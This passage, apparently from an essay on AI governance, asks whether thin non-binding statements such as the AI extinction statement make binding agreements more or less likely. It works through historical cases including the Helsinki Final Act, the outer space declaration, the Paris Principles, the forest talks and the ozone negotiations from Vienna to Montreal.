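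Air pollution in Europe is a good example. In the 1960s the Nordic countries complained to Britain about pollution drifting across the sea. They took the problem to the Council of Europe, then to the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, and finally to a UN economic commission and the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which both included the communist countries. There the issue became part of wider East-West relations, and in 1979 governments adopted the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution.

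The acid rain convention was fairly thin. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) reports that states hardly agreed on how serious acid rain was, so they provided for monitoring and research instead of cuts. The research reduced the uncertainty and helped persuade governments to act. By the time Gehring wrote, governments had added eight protocols. This is the strongest example in favor of leaving the remedy open, but the governments had also arranged for research to find out what the remedy should be.

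A mandate can take a long time to produce results. European governments adopted a convention on human rights in 1950, but its court did not find a violation until about 18 years later and had issued only nine judgments by 1970. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. Bodansky and Diringer attribute its later success largely to trust, which grew as governments watched the judges at work. AI changes from month to month, so it may not allow for such a slow start.

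A new meeting does not oblige anyone to agree, either. Environmental negotiators mostly work under a consensus rule, which means they adopt a text only if no participant objects. Gehring points out that this has some advantages over a unanimous vote, because indifferent governments count as agreeing and a passage is hard to reopen once delegates have removed the objections to it. But a government determined to stop a measure can keep objecting at every meeting. Bodansky and Diringer favour gradual progress, but they say there is "nothing inevitable" about it and that regimes sometimes move backwards when governments lose interest.

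### Holding governments to their words

At the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. To get the West to accept the borders of Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union had to accept language on human rights and the freer movement of people and ideas. The document was a political statement, not a treaty, according to American Diplomacy's *Helsinki and Human Rights* (2014). Many people assumed that the communist governments would ignore the parts they disliked, and that they could cite another of its principles, which barred states from interfering in each other's internal affairs.

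Dissidents took the human rights clauses seriously. The Moscow Helsinki Group began recording violations, and similar groups followed elsewhere. They had somewhere to send their complaints because the signatories had agreed to meet two years later to review how they were carrying out the agreement, and they kept meeting after that (Snyder 2016, *Symbolic Politics*). American embassies in the region began assigning diplomats to human rights and keeping in touch with independent thinkers (Atlantic Council, *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*).

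The Czechoslovak government regarded its human rights promise in the Helsinki Final Act as an insignificant concession. Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* describes how the dissidents behind Charter 77 saw that the regime badly wanted Western recognition, and so accused it of breaking its word. Western newspapers published their manifesto in January 1977. Their case was stronger than it would have been with the Final Act alone, because Czechoslovakia had also ratified two binding UN human rights covenants.

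A government may make a promise to win approval without expecting to be held to it. If critics later quote the promise, the government finds it awkward to disown because it still wants the approval, so it may make concessions. Political scientists call this *rhetorical entrapment*. Frank Schimmelfennig used the idea to explain why the European Union admitted the countries of Eastern Europe. He argued that some members expected to lose from enlargement but could not openly oppose it after decades of speeches about a united Europe. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova thought the decision could be explained without entrapment, because the existing members stood to gain from enlargement overall.

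A similar dispute surrounds Helsinki. *The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) argues that the Final Act gave opposition groups a common platform and contributed directly to the fall of communism. Thomas was responding to sceptics who doubt that international norms have much effect on domestic politics, and considerable evidence supports them. The Czechoslovak government responded to Charter 77 with a wave of repression. The Moscow Helsinki Group disbanded in 1982, after the authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of its members. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 after years of economic trouble, and after Mikhail Gorbachev had decided not to send in troops.

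The two accounts are compatible. Gorbachev's decision may explain why the regimes fell when they did, and the Helsinki groups help explain why an organised opposition was ready to replace them. Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77, became president of Czechoslovakia that December. But it is hard to tell how much the Final Act added, since dissidents and strikers had challenged these governments well before 1975.

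Even on Thomas's view, Helsinki is limited evidence that thin statements make binding agreement more likely. The Final Act runs to some 40,000 words and set out what named governments were to do and when they would next have to account for it. It never became a treaty. Critics used it to press governments, which is valuable, but a government under pressure may change its behaviour without accepting a new legal duty.

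This kind of pressure works only when a promise is definite enough to break, critics are free to speak, and the signatory cares what they think. AI companies in democracies are exposed to critics and usually care about their reputations. But the promise in the extinction statement is too vague for critics to show that a signer has broken it. The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima would be easier to use for this kind of pressure.

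### Copying a declaration into a treaty

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) is perhaps the clearest case of a non-binding text that became law. The Assembly adopted these principles for outer space without a vote in December 1963. All nine reappear in the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967. The treaty's preamble cites the declaration, and several articles repeat it almost word for word.

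United Nations (2002), a collection of the UN's space treaties and principles, makes it possible to follow individual rules from one text to the next:

| Subject | 1963 declaration | 1967 treaty | Later treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No state may claim any part of space | The same, with the Moon named | |
| Private companies | States must authorise and supervise them | The same | |
| Astronauts in distress | States must help them and return them safely | The same, plus a duty to report dangers in space | 1968 agreement on rescue |
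| Damage | The launching state is liable | The same | 1972 convention on liability |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | None in orbit or on the Moon | |

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit had also appeared earlier, in another General Assembly resolution from October 1963. Most of the treaty drafters' work was therefore already done, though they added some provisions that neither resolution contained, such as a right to visit other countries' stations on the Moon.

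The drafters could copy so much because the declaration was already specific. It held states responsible even for what private companies did, and it settled who would pay for damage from a falling satellite. It had no deadlines or inspector, but it was much more detailed than the extinction statement. If the General Assembly had declared only that the risks of space travel should be a global priority, the drafters would have had to negotiate everything beyond that one sentence.

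One of the nine principles, which required states to explore space "for the benefit and in the interests of all mankind", really was thin. The drafters put it into the treaty with small changes, and it became binding without becoming much clearer. In 1996 the General Assembly adopted a new declaration on international cooperation for the benefit of all states.

Other voluntary rules have become binding in the same way. In the late 1980s governments set up a voluntary system under which exporters of dangerous chemicals and pesticides needed the importing country's informed consent. They made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. Voluntary guidelines on hazardous waste led to a treaty, the Basel Convention, within two years. Bodansky and Diringer think such a trial period helps because states can see whether a policy works before they commit to it. A statement that proposes no remedy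 can't help in this way, because it gives states no policy to try.

Being specific is not enough, though. Between 1982 and 1996, the General Assembly adopted four more sets of principles on space, covering satellite television, observation of the Earth from orbit, nuclear power in spacecraft and international cooperation. Some were detailed, but only the first of the five sets has become a treaty of its own.

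The early date probably helped. In 1963 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could occupy the Moon, and each had reason to fear that the other would get there first, so a ban on territorial claims protected both and required them to give up little. More was at stake by 1979, when the General Assembly adopted a further treaty declaring the Moon's natural resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

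## How could a thin statement make binding agreement less likely?

Readers may be badly wrong to assume that nine people who sign the same sentence all favour acting on it. Suppose three of the signers want licences for AI developers, three want a pause in training and three want international inspections. Each signer gains 6 units if governments adopt the remedy she favours, and loses 2 units for each other remedy they adopt, because she considers it a distraction.

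When the nine vote on whether to adopt licences or do nothing, licences lose by six votes to three. The pause and the inspections fail by the same margin, although any of the three remedies would bring the group a net gain of (3 × 6) − (6 × 2) = 6 units. A minister who had trusted the signatures and proposed licences would find six of her nine supposed allies opposing her, and she might not try again.

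These signers prefer nothing to the wrong remedy, so learning what the others intend to do doesn't solve this problem, although it could when governments only needed to pick the same remedy. A package of all three remedies could solve it, because every signer would gain 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 units and the vote would be nine to nil. But nobody will offer a package before noticing the split, and the joint statement hides it. Separate letters from the three camps would have revealed it immediately. If each signer lost 4 units instead of 2 from each unwanted remedy, even the package would fail, though the statement would still have the same nine signers.

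The statement did not cause the split, and without it the nine might never have spoken to each other. It does harm only if it delays the discovery of the split, for instance because the signers avoid arguing in public in order to appear united. They may also all think doing nothing is the worst outcome, and then any of the three remedies would beat it. Calling the risk a "global priority" suggests something like this, but the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement did not ask signers for their second choices. They could have asked each signer privately to rank several remedies, including doing nothing.

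### Not knowing where the danger begins

A text that leaves out causes usually also leaves out the point at which the danger begins. A 2012 experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggests that this omission matters a great deal. Groups of ten students had to put enough chips into a common pool to avert a disaster that would cost each of them money. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200. Most groups that knew the number averted the disaster, even when they were unsure how much money the disaster would cost them. Cooperation collapsed in the groups that didn't know the number.

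In a simplified version of the game, ten players must contribute 100 chips between them to prevent a disaster that would cost each player €15. Each chip costs €1. If the other nine have given 10 chips each, the last player can avoid a certain loss of €15 by paying €10, so she pays. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays €1 for it. Each player therefore keeps her money, and uncertainty has turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

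More generally, if the range is *R* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*R* to the player who buys it, so buying it makes sense only if *R* is below 15. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would change nothing, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 would make cooperation possible. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour near it was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty.

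The extinction statement made clear how bad the disaster would be but didn't identify which systems or capabilities would be dangerous. If the experiments are a guide, that omission was a serious one, whereas leaving out how many people might die in lesser disasters mattered little. A government that doesn't know whether the next model or the one after it will be dangerous gains little from holding back one model on its own. This may help explain how company heads could sincerely sign the statement and continue training.

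A longer statement could not have supplied a number that nobody knew, though. Naming a danger also seems better than not mentioning it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study of the same problem, reviews the earlier experiments and reports that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. It adds that the extra cooperation may still not be enough to keep countries out of danger.

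Governments could also agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Each would then know what the others regard as a breach. This wouldn't fully recreate the game with a known threshold, because a government that privately doubts that disaster begins at the limit still has a reason to go slightly over it. Someone would have to punish governments that did.

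### Firm and flexible wording

Diplomats who can't agree on a strict duty often settle for a looser one, assuming it will achieve at least part of what they wanted. This assumption is hard to test because they tend to use loose wording for the duties that governments find most burdensome. If governments later neglect those duties, the cause may be the burden rather than the wording.

Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found a text that largely avoids this problem. In October 1991, about fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris to discuss national human rights institutions, public bodies that investigate abuses and advise on laws. Hardly anyone expected a formal document, but four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted one behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the third day without debate. Two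 years later, the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, known as the Paris Principles, unchanged and without a vote.

Governments therefore had almost no chance to weaken the clauses they disliked. Whether a safeguard got firm or flexible wording depended largely on which national models the drafters happened to know. One participant recalled that the drafters had no Google and hadn't heard of Spain's human rights ombudsman.

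Linos and Pegram studied 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. The Paris Principles recommend eight of them firmly, mostly with the word "shall". They recommend nine flexibly, in vague, optional or conditional terms such as "may", and don't mention the other five. Institutions founded before the meeting had 63 per cent of the firmly worded safeguards and 64 per cent of the flexibly worded ones, and experts rated the two groups as equally hard to put into practice. (The experts did think the firmly worded ones slightly more important, but Linos and Pegram surveyed them some twenty years after the meeting, when the Principles may have shaped their views.)

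The table gives the estimated probability that an institution founded after the meeting had a given safeguard.

| Safeguard in the Paris Principles | All countries | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| Firmly recommended | 74% | 73% | 81% |

Flexible recommendations made no detectable difference compared with leaving a safeguard out, but firm ones had a large effect, even though the whole document was non-binding. Surprisingly, authoritarian governments followed the firm recommendations more closely than other governments did.

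Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. In authoritarian states, the probability of including a firmly recommended safeguard rose from 65 to 81 per cent, while the probability of including a flexibly recommended one fell from 64 to 44 per cent. Linos and Pegram suspect that governments that wanted to look respectable without creating a powerful watchdog included the safeguards outsiders could easily check and often left out the others. They call this result more tentative, since the institutions founded before and after the meeting belong to different countries, and the estimate rests on only 30 authoritarian states.

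A politician can use flexible wording to defend a weaker institution, as one did in Chile. Most human rights institutions in Latin America can hear complaints from individuals, but the one that Chile created in 2009 can't. The minister responsible, Antonio Viera-Gallo, defended the omission by saying that this power was "not indispensable" under the Paris Principles. He could make that argument because the Principles mention complaints but treat the power to hear them as optional. A UN representative objected that Chile's institution would be the only one in the region without it.

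The extinction statement contains no firm duties, so nobody could meet its firm parts and neglect the rest. The finding is more worrying for agreements that mix firm and flexible wording. If an AI agreement firmly required companies to publish a safety policy but only encouraged them to limit dangerous training, we should expect them to publish policies and neglect the limits. Linos and Pegram gave a similar warning about the 2015 Paris climate agreement in Good Authority, a political science website. They feared that governments would concentrate on its firmly worded duties to cut emissions and neglect its flexibly worded provisions on adapting to a warmer climate.

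Flexible wording does have two advantages. It may attract more participants. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan would have created institutions sooner under looser Principles, though war or dictatorship would still have prevented this in most of the other countries without an institution. Flexible wording may also stay relevant for longer. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021) argues that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. An AI treaty that listed today's training methods precisely could be obsolete before it entered into force. But negotiators can set firm rules on who must report what to whom, and let a technical committee update the definitions.

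### Agreements that ask for little

Governments mostly keep the agreements they make, but this may be because those agreements require little of them. In the 1990s a group of scholars took the high rate of compliance as evidence that treaties work well without punishments, and that violations are usually due to confusion or a lack of money. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with an analogy. A school board member wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent has done any harm, so she counts wrong notes at concerts. Her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as those in a district that didn't cut rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

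Governments also choose which treaties to sign. If they sign only those that require what they would have done anyway, they will achieve almost nothing despite near-perfect compliance. This is why Downs and his co-authors wanted to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires governments to change their behavior, as well as compliance.

They expected deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement, because each side has more to gain by cheating. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by suspending the agreement. A cut of 5 per cent holds if cheating brings a suspension of two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Different assumptions would change these figures, but deeper cuts would still need stronger enforcement.

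They found several shallow agreements. The second strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries around the Mediterranean reached a consensus on pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. Governments eventually had more success with oil tankers. For more than two decades they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but crews routinely ignored them. In 1978 governments began requiring ships to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect.

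One counterexample is the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, which cut warheads by about 40 per cent with no formal punishments. Downs and colleagues attribute this to the collapse of the Soviet system. They may be right, but that explanation makes their theory harder to refute. Depth is also much harder to measure than compliance, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty.

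A thin statement could lead to a shallow treaty because its organisers try to attract as many signatories as possible, including reluctant ones. If the same parties then negotiate a treaty by consensus, the most reluctant among them decides how demanding it will be. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three political scientists argued that there is a rational case for organisations that start with a small membership and expand. The keenest states set demanding rules first, and others join later if they are willing to accept them.

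Suppose five equally large countries would agree to cut some dangerous activity by at most 50, 40, 30, 10 and 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Cuts | Sum of the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all five | 5% each | 25 |
| One rule for the three keenest | 30% each | 90 |
| A separate level for each country | 50%, 40%, 30%, 10%, 5% | 135 |

With a common rule, the group of three achieves far more than all five. But it would achieve little if most of the activity took place in the two reluctant countries or moved there. That is a serious worry for AI, because the companies that build the most capable models are based in only a few countries, and those countries may not be the keenest.

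The last row comes from an objection the political scientist Michael Gilligan raised in 2004. He showed that theorists had found a trade-off between breadth and depth partly because they assumed that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant country can join without holding the others back, so a broad treaty need not be shallow. Downs and his co-authors had themselves written in 1996 that they did not know whether the trade-off was real. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested it in 2013 using data on about 200 environmental treaties, and found it much weaker than many people had supposed.

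### When countries set their own targets

A country that chooses its own level of commitment may also choose one that requires no effort, or promise more than it delivers. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, governments set their own targets and then review each other's progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such reviews help.

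They divided 195 students into 39 groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip a student contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero only at 100. In that range, contributing another €1 chip was worth €0.45 to the student and €2.25 to the group as a whole, so each student was tempted to leave the expense to others.

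The students first chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, and finally contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

In every version, the average pledge was below the group target and the average contribution was below the pledge. Reviews raised what the students proposed and pledged more than what they contributed. Groups did best when students knew that the others would grade them at the end. Contributions were then 19 per cent higher than without reviews, and the average risk of disaster was 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent, though the difference in contributions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.112). No group with low pledges contributed a lot, but several with high pledges contributed little.

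Pledges seemed more useful in the Magdeburg experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, where players knew how much they had to give to avoid the danger. In the 2016 game, no amount short of everything was sure to avoid it. This is another reason to doubt that goodwill and publicity can make up for a text that leaves the danger vague.

A fall in risk from 84 to 62 per cent would be valuable if it were real. But someone who looked only at the targets and pledges would have thought the groups were doing much better than they were. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that negotiators should carry out the Paris Agreement and immediately begin developing other kinds of agreement to supplement it. Negotiators may feel less need to develop these once they have signed something.

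### A declaration instead of a treaty

Before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, many developed countries wanted a binding convention on forests. Developing countries with large forests, led by Malaysia and India, saw this as an attempt to control how they used their own land. The summit produced conventions on climate change and biodiversity, but on forests it produced only the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding". The principles have fifteen headings and many subclauses, but they are thin because they set no deadlines or targets and give nobody the job of checking compliance. In the preamble, governments present them as a first global consensus and commit to keep reviewing whether the principles are adequate.

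Governments never adopted the forest convention. *The Development of Global Forest Policy* describes what came instead, from an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests in the mid-1990s to the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000. In 2007 they agreed on another non-binding text on forests.

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls the UN Forum on Forests a hollow institution. In *Hostage to Norms* (2005), he points out that governments deliberately gave it no power to make decisions. He argues that they created it anyway because governments feel obliged to deal with environmental problems together. Walking away from failed talks would have broken that norm, so they created a body that let them keep meeting without having to decide anything.

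The Helsinki dissidents embarrassed their governments by exploiting the governments' wish to appear cooperative. A government with the same wish can use an empty institution to satisfy critics with little effort, before they ask for more. Dimitrov said in the Ecopolitics Podcast episode *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021) that states use such bodies as an excuse to say, "We don't need anything else."

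But the forest talks had already deadlocked in 1992, when there was no forum to use as an excuse. The countries that opposed a convention had a strong interest in doing so, and would probably have kept opposing it even if the summit had produced no text on forests. The non-binding principles look more like a result of the deadlock than its cause. The principles also didn't stop governments from passing enforceable laws outside the UN talks. The United States banned trade in illegally harvested timber in 2008, and the European Union adopted a law against placing it on the European market in 2010.

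Dimitrov's account adds a reason why a deadlock may last. Opponents of a treaty can point to the existing forum, and its supporters spend their time attending the forum's meetings. To show that this made a difference, we would need to find governments that were ready to press for a convention and gave up because the forum existed. A weak declaration can't do much harm in this way where hardly anyone is asking for a treaty, but it is more worrying where pressure for one is strong, because it could relieve that pressure.

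### Old wording as the default

UN negotiators often settle an argument by returning to *agreed language*, wording that governments accepted in an earlier text. Waibel observes in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements* that such wording can save effort and make the law more certain, but may also have a "dark side". In commercial contracts, companies use standard clauses to gain an advantage over consumers, and he thinks we know little about how the equivalent works between states.

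When agreement requires consensus, a thin statement may give governments that oppose stronger terms a ready alternative. Suppose governments have declared that companies should develop AI "responsibly", and a few years later most of them want to require safety tests. One government objects and proposes repeating the old sentence. The others have already accepted that sentence, so they can hardly call it unacceptable. They can repeat it, drop the subject or let the meeting fail. Without the earlier declaration, the objector would have had to propose and defend a weak sentence of its own.

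Climate negotiators met this problem with coal. At Glasgow in 2021 they were about to call for a "phase-out" of coal power without carbon capture when India, with China's support, insisted on "phasedown". The next year India itself proposed extending the phasedown to all fossil fuels. Dozens of countries agreed, but oil producers didn't, and the final text repeated the Glasgow wording on coal. Governments didn't agree to call for a transition away from fossil fuels until 2023.

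The same rule also protects strong wording, so in 2022 a government that regretted the sentence on coal couldn't easily remove it. A thin text with one firm clause therefore gives its supporters something to defend at later meetings, while a text that is vague throughout mostly helps those who oppose further commitments. The declaration on outer space didn't hinder later agreement, because governments were content to copy most of it into a treaty.

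Negotiators can also change what happens when they fail to agree. Under the old rules of world trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because the members had to adopt it by consensus. Downs and colleagues describe how the members reversed this default when they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Similarly, a statement on AI could require signatories to start reporting large training runs after two years unless they all vote to cancel the requirement. But reluctant governments would probably notice this and refuse to sign.

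They might also find a way around it later. The trade organisation still appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments for years. Since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case, so a government that loses can often stall the ruling by appealing.

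## Why did the ozone framework lead to cuts sooner than the climate framework?

Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and another on the climate in 1992. Neither required any country to cut its emissions by a stated amount. By 1998, eleven years after governments signed the ozone protocol, they had revised it seven times and the ozone layer's recovery looked secure. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) points out that in 2008, eleven years after the first climate protocol, countries were only starting to apply its limits. Since both conventions lacked specific required cuts, that lack can't by itself explain why the ozone effort moved so much faster.

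### The Vienna Convention and its missing controls

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that these gases drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

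The governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) decided in 1981 to prepare a framework convention. Experts from 50 countries negotiated from January 1982 to January 1985. They agreed on most of the convention but not on a protocol to limit CFCs, so they sent the diplomats two rival drafts. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) contains both. Canada, the United States and their allies wanted each government to choose one of four options, most of them aimed at aerosol sprays. The European Economic Community preferred to stop companies from adding capacity to make CFCs. The table compares the two drafts with the protocol that governments signed in Montreal in 1987.

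| | North American and allied draft, 1985 | European draft, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | For example, 80% less CFC in aerosols, or 20% less CFC use overall, within four years | No new capacity for two CFCs, and 30% less use in aerosols | Half the 1986 level of five CFCs, in all uses, from mid-1998 |
| Trade with outsiders | No ban | No ban | Banned |
| Later changes | Parties review the limits | Parties review the limits | Two-thirds of parties can tighten the cuts for everyone |

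Each side had a good argument against the other. The American expert said that European capacity so far exceeded current production that the damage might be irreparable before the cap had any effect. The Europeans replied that restrictions on aerosols would leave other uses free to grow. Aerosol use of the two main CFCs had fallen by 51 per cent since 1976, while other uses had risen by 56 per cent.

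Each side had also proposed roughly what it was already doing. The United States had restricted aerosols in the 1970s, and the Europeans already had a capacity cap. Either draft would have required little change from the governments that wrote it, making it shallow in the terms that Downs and his co-authors later used.

In March 1985, delegates from 36 states adopted UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which contains no controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. It requires governments to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer, but they must limit an activity only if it is found to have harmful effects or to be likely to have them, and only as far as their means allow. Their more definite duties are to monitor the ozone layer, share research and technical information, and report to regular meetings of the parties. The convention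 mentions CFCs only in an annex on research.

On the same day, the delegates adopted a separate resolution on CFCs. In it, they asked UNEP to convene a new working group, asked governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". UNEP's *Draft Resolution on a Protocol Concerning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) is dated the day the conference opened, so some delegates had apparently expected from the start to leave without controls.

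The resolution kept the talks going, and diplomats met in Montreal on schedule in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. The failed protocol talks may have helped too. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the experts in January 1985 that their work had created "a well of mutual trust". This is weak evidence, because he was thanking them at a closing session, but they had at least learned exactly where they disagreed.

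Postponing the controls also seems to have produced deeper ones. If the delegates in Vienna had compromised between the two drafts, the resulting controls would probably have been much weaker than those in the 1987 protocol. This is a reason to leave the remedy open, provided that something changes governments' positions in the meantime.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

The Montreal Protocol required governments to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut both by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. It also required them to freeze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these substances could wait ten years longer.

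The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore can't meet its limit by closing a factory and buying the same chemicals from abroad.

Parties also had to stop trading the controlled substances with countries outside the protocol, and later to stop importing products containing them from those countries. Suppose a country outside the protocol sells refrigerators containing CFCs to 20 others. It loses a quarter of its export market if five of them have joined, and three-quarters if 15 have. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, until joining is cheaper. In Chwe's terms, the trade ban turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem.

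Barrett regards this ban as the main reason countries joined and complied. The threat was enough, so members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because carrying it out would also have stopped production from moving to countries without limits.

The negotiators also made the cuts easy to tighten. If members can't reach consensus on a deeper cut in a substance the protocol already covers, two-thirds of them can adopt it, as long as that majority is representative enough. In 1987 this meant it had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the covered substances. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new substance still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

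Governments used these powers quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 rich countries brought this forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

The London meeting also set up a fund through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." India and China joined only after the fund existed.

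### Why did the ozone talks succeed?

The popular explanation is the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear" when scientists discovered the hole in 1985, after which leaders acted together. British scientists published the discovery two months after the Vienna conference, reporting that early-spring ozone over part of Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers discarded such low readings as errors.

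Benedick (2005) gave a different account in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He said that during the negotiations most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly. It did not fit their models and might have had natural causes, and thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. An expedition to Antarctica announced its first results about two weeks after governments signed the protocol, and scientists did not establish that CFCs were to blame until March 1988.

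The dates support Benedick's main point. Proof that CFCs caused the hole came after governments agreed to the 1987 cuts, so it can't explain them, though it helps explain why governments tightened them so quickly afterwards. Still, Benedick has an interest in portraying the protocol as an act of foresight, and the hole could have frightened politicians before anyone had explained it.

The hole also revealed a threshold that nobody had predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation broke down when players didn't know where the threshold was. The diplomats in Montreal didn't know the threshold for ozone either, but they had a trade ban to discourage free riders, and some of their governments had good reason to cut CFCs whatever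 the others did.

The small number of large producers may also explain the difference. A few companies are easier to regulate than many, but they can also organise more easily against regulation. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick says it relied heavily on the claims of a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. His delegation once came across an official European instruction on Atochem's letterhead.

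In September 1986, three months before the formal talks began, an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs announced that it would accept international controls. The alliance and its largest producer, DuPont, still doubted that drastic cuts were necessary, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They probably accepted controls partly to avoid a disadvantage against European competitors. A 1977 law already allowed the US government to restrict CFCs without conclusive proof of harm, and an international rule would apply to European companies too.

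The same companies were well placed to develop and sell replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that this let them decide how far politicians could go, because a ban would achieve little until substitutes reached the market.

But substitutes for CFCs were not readily available in 1987. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* that earlier studies had judged that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 to 50 per cent at any price. People who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to refute the industry. The Montreal Protocol changed this by setting up independent expert panels, including one on technology, to advise the parties each time they reviewed the controls. Thousands of scientists and industry experts have since taken part in this work.

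Companies also had a new reason to look for substitutes, since the market for CFCs was now certain to shrink. Four months after the Montreal conference, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for replacements. AT&T announced that a solvent made from citrus fruit could clean its circuit boards, and other electronics firms changed their manufacturing so that they didn't need CFCs. Substitutes therefore became available partly because of the protocol. Still, regulation can't produce a cheap replacement for everything, and the negotiators were lucky that chemists found these so fast.

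Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) attributes the difference between the two protocols largely to what the United States expected to gain and lose. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had been the only country to cut CFCs, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated American costs of about $325 billion and benefits of about $12 billion.

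The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) replied that this comparison made the two problems look too similar. Far more activities cause climate change, and governments need a much wider range of measures to address it. Magraw also distrusted cost-benefit analysis, whose results depend on how much weight economists give to harm in the distant future and abroad. But the gap in the ozone case is so large that reasonable changes to the method would hardly close it.

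Late in the ozone negotiations, some US officials tried to reverse the American position, claiming among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls.

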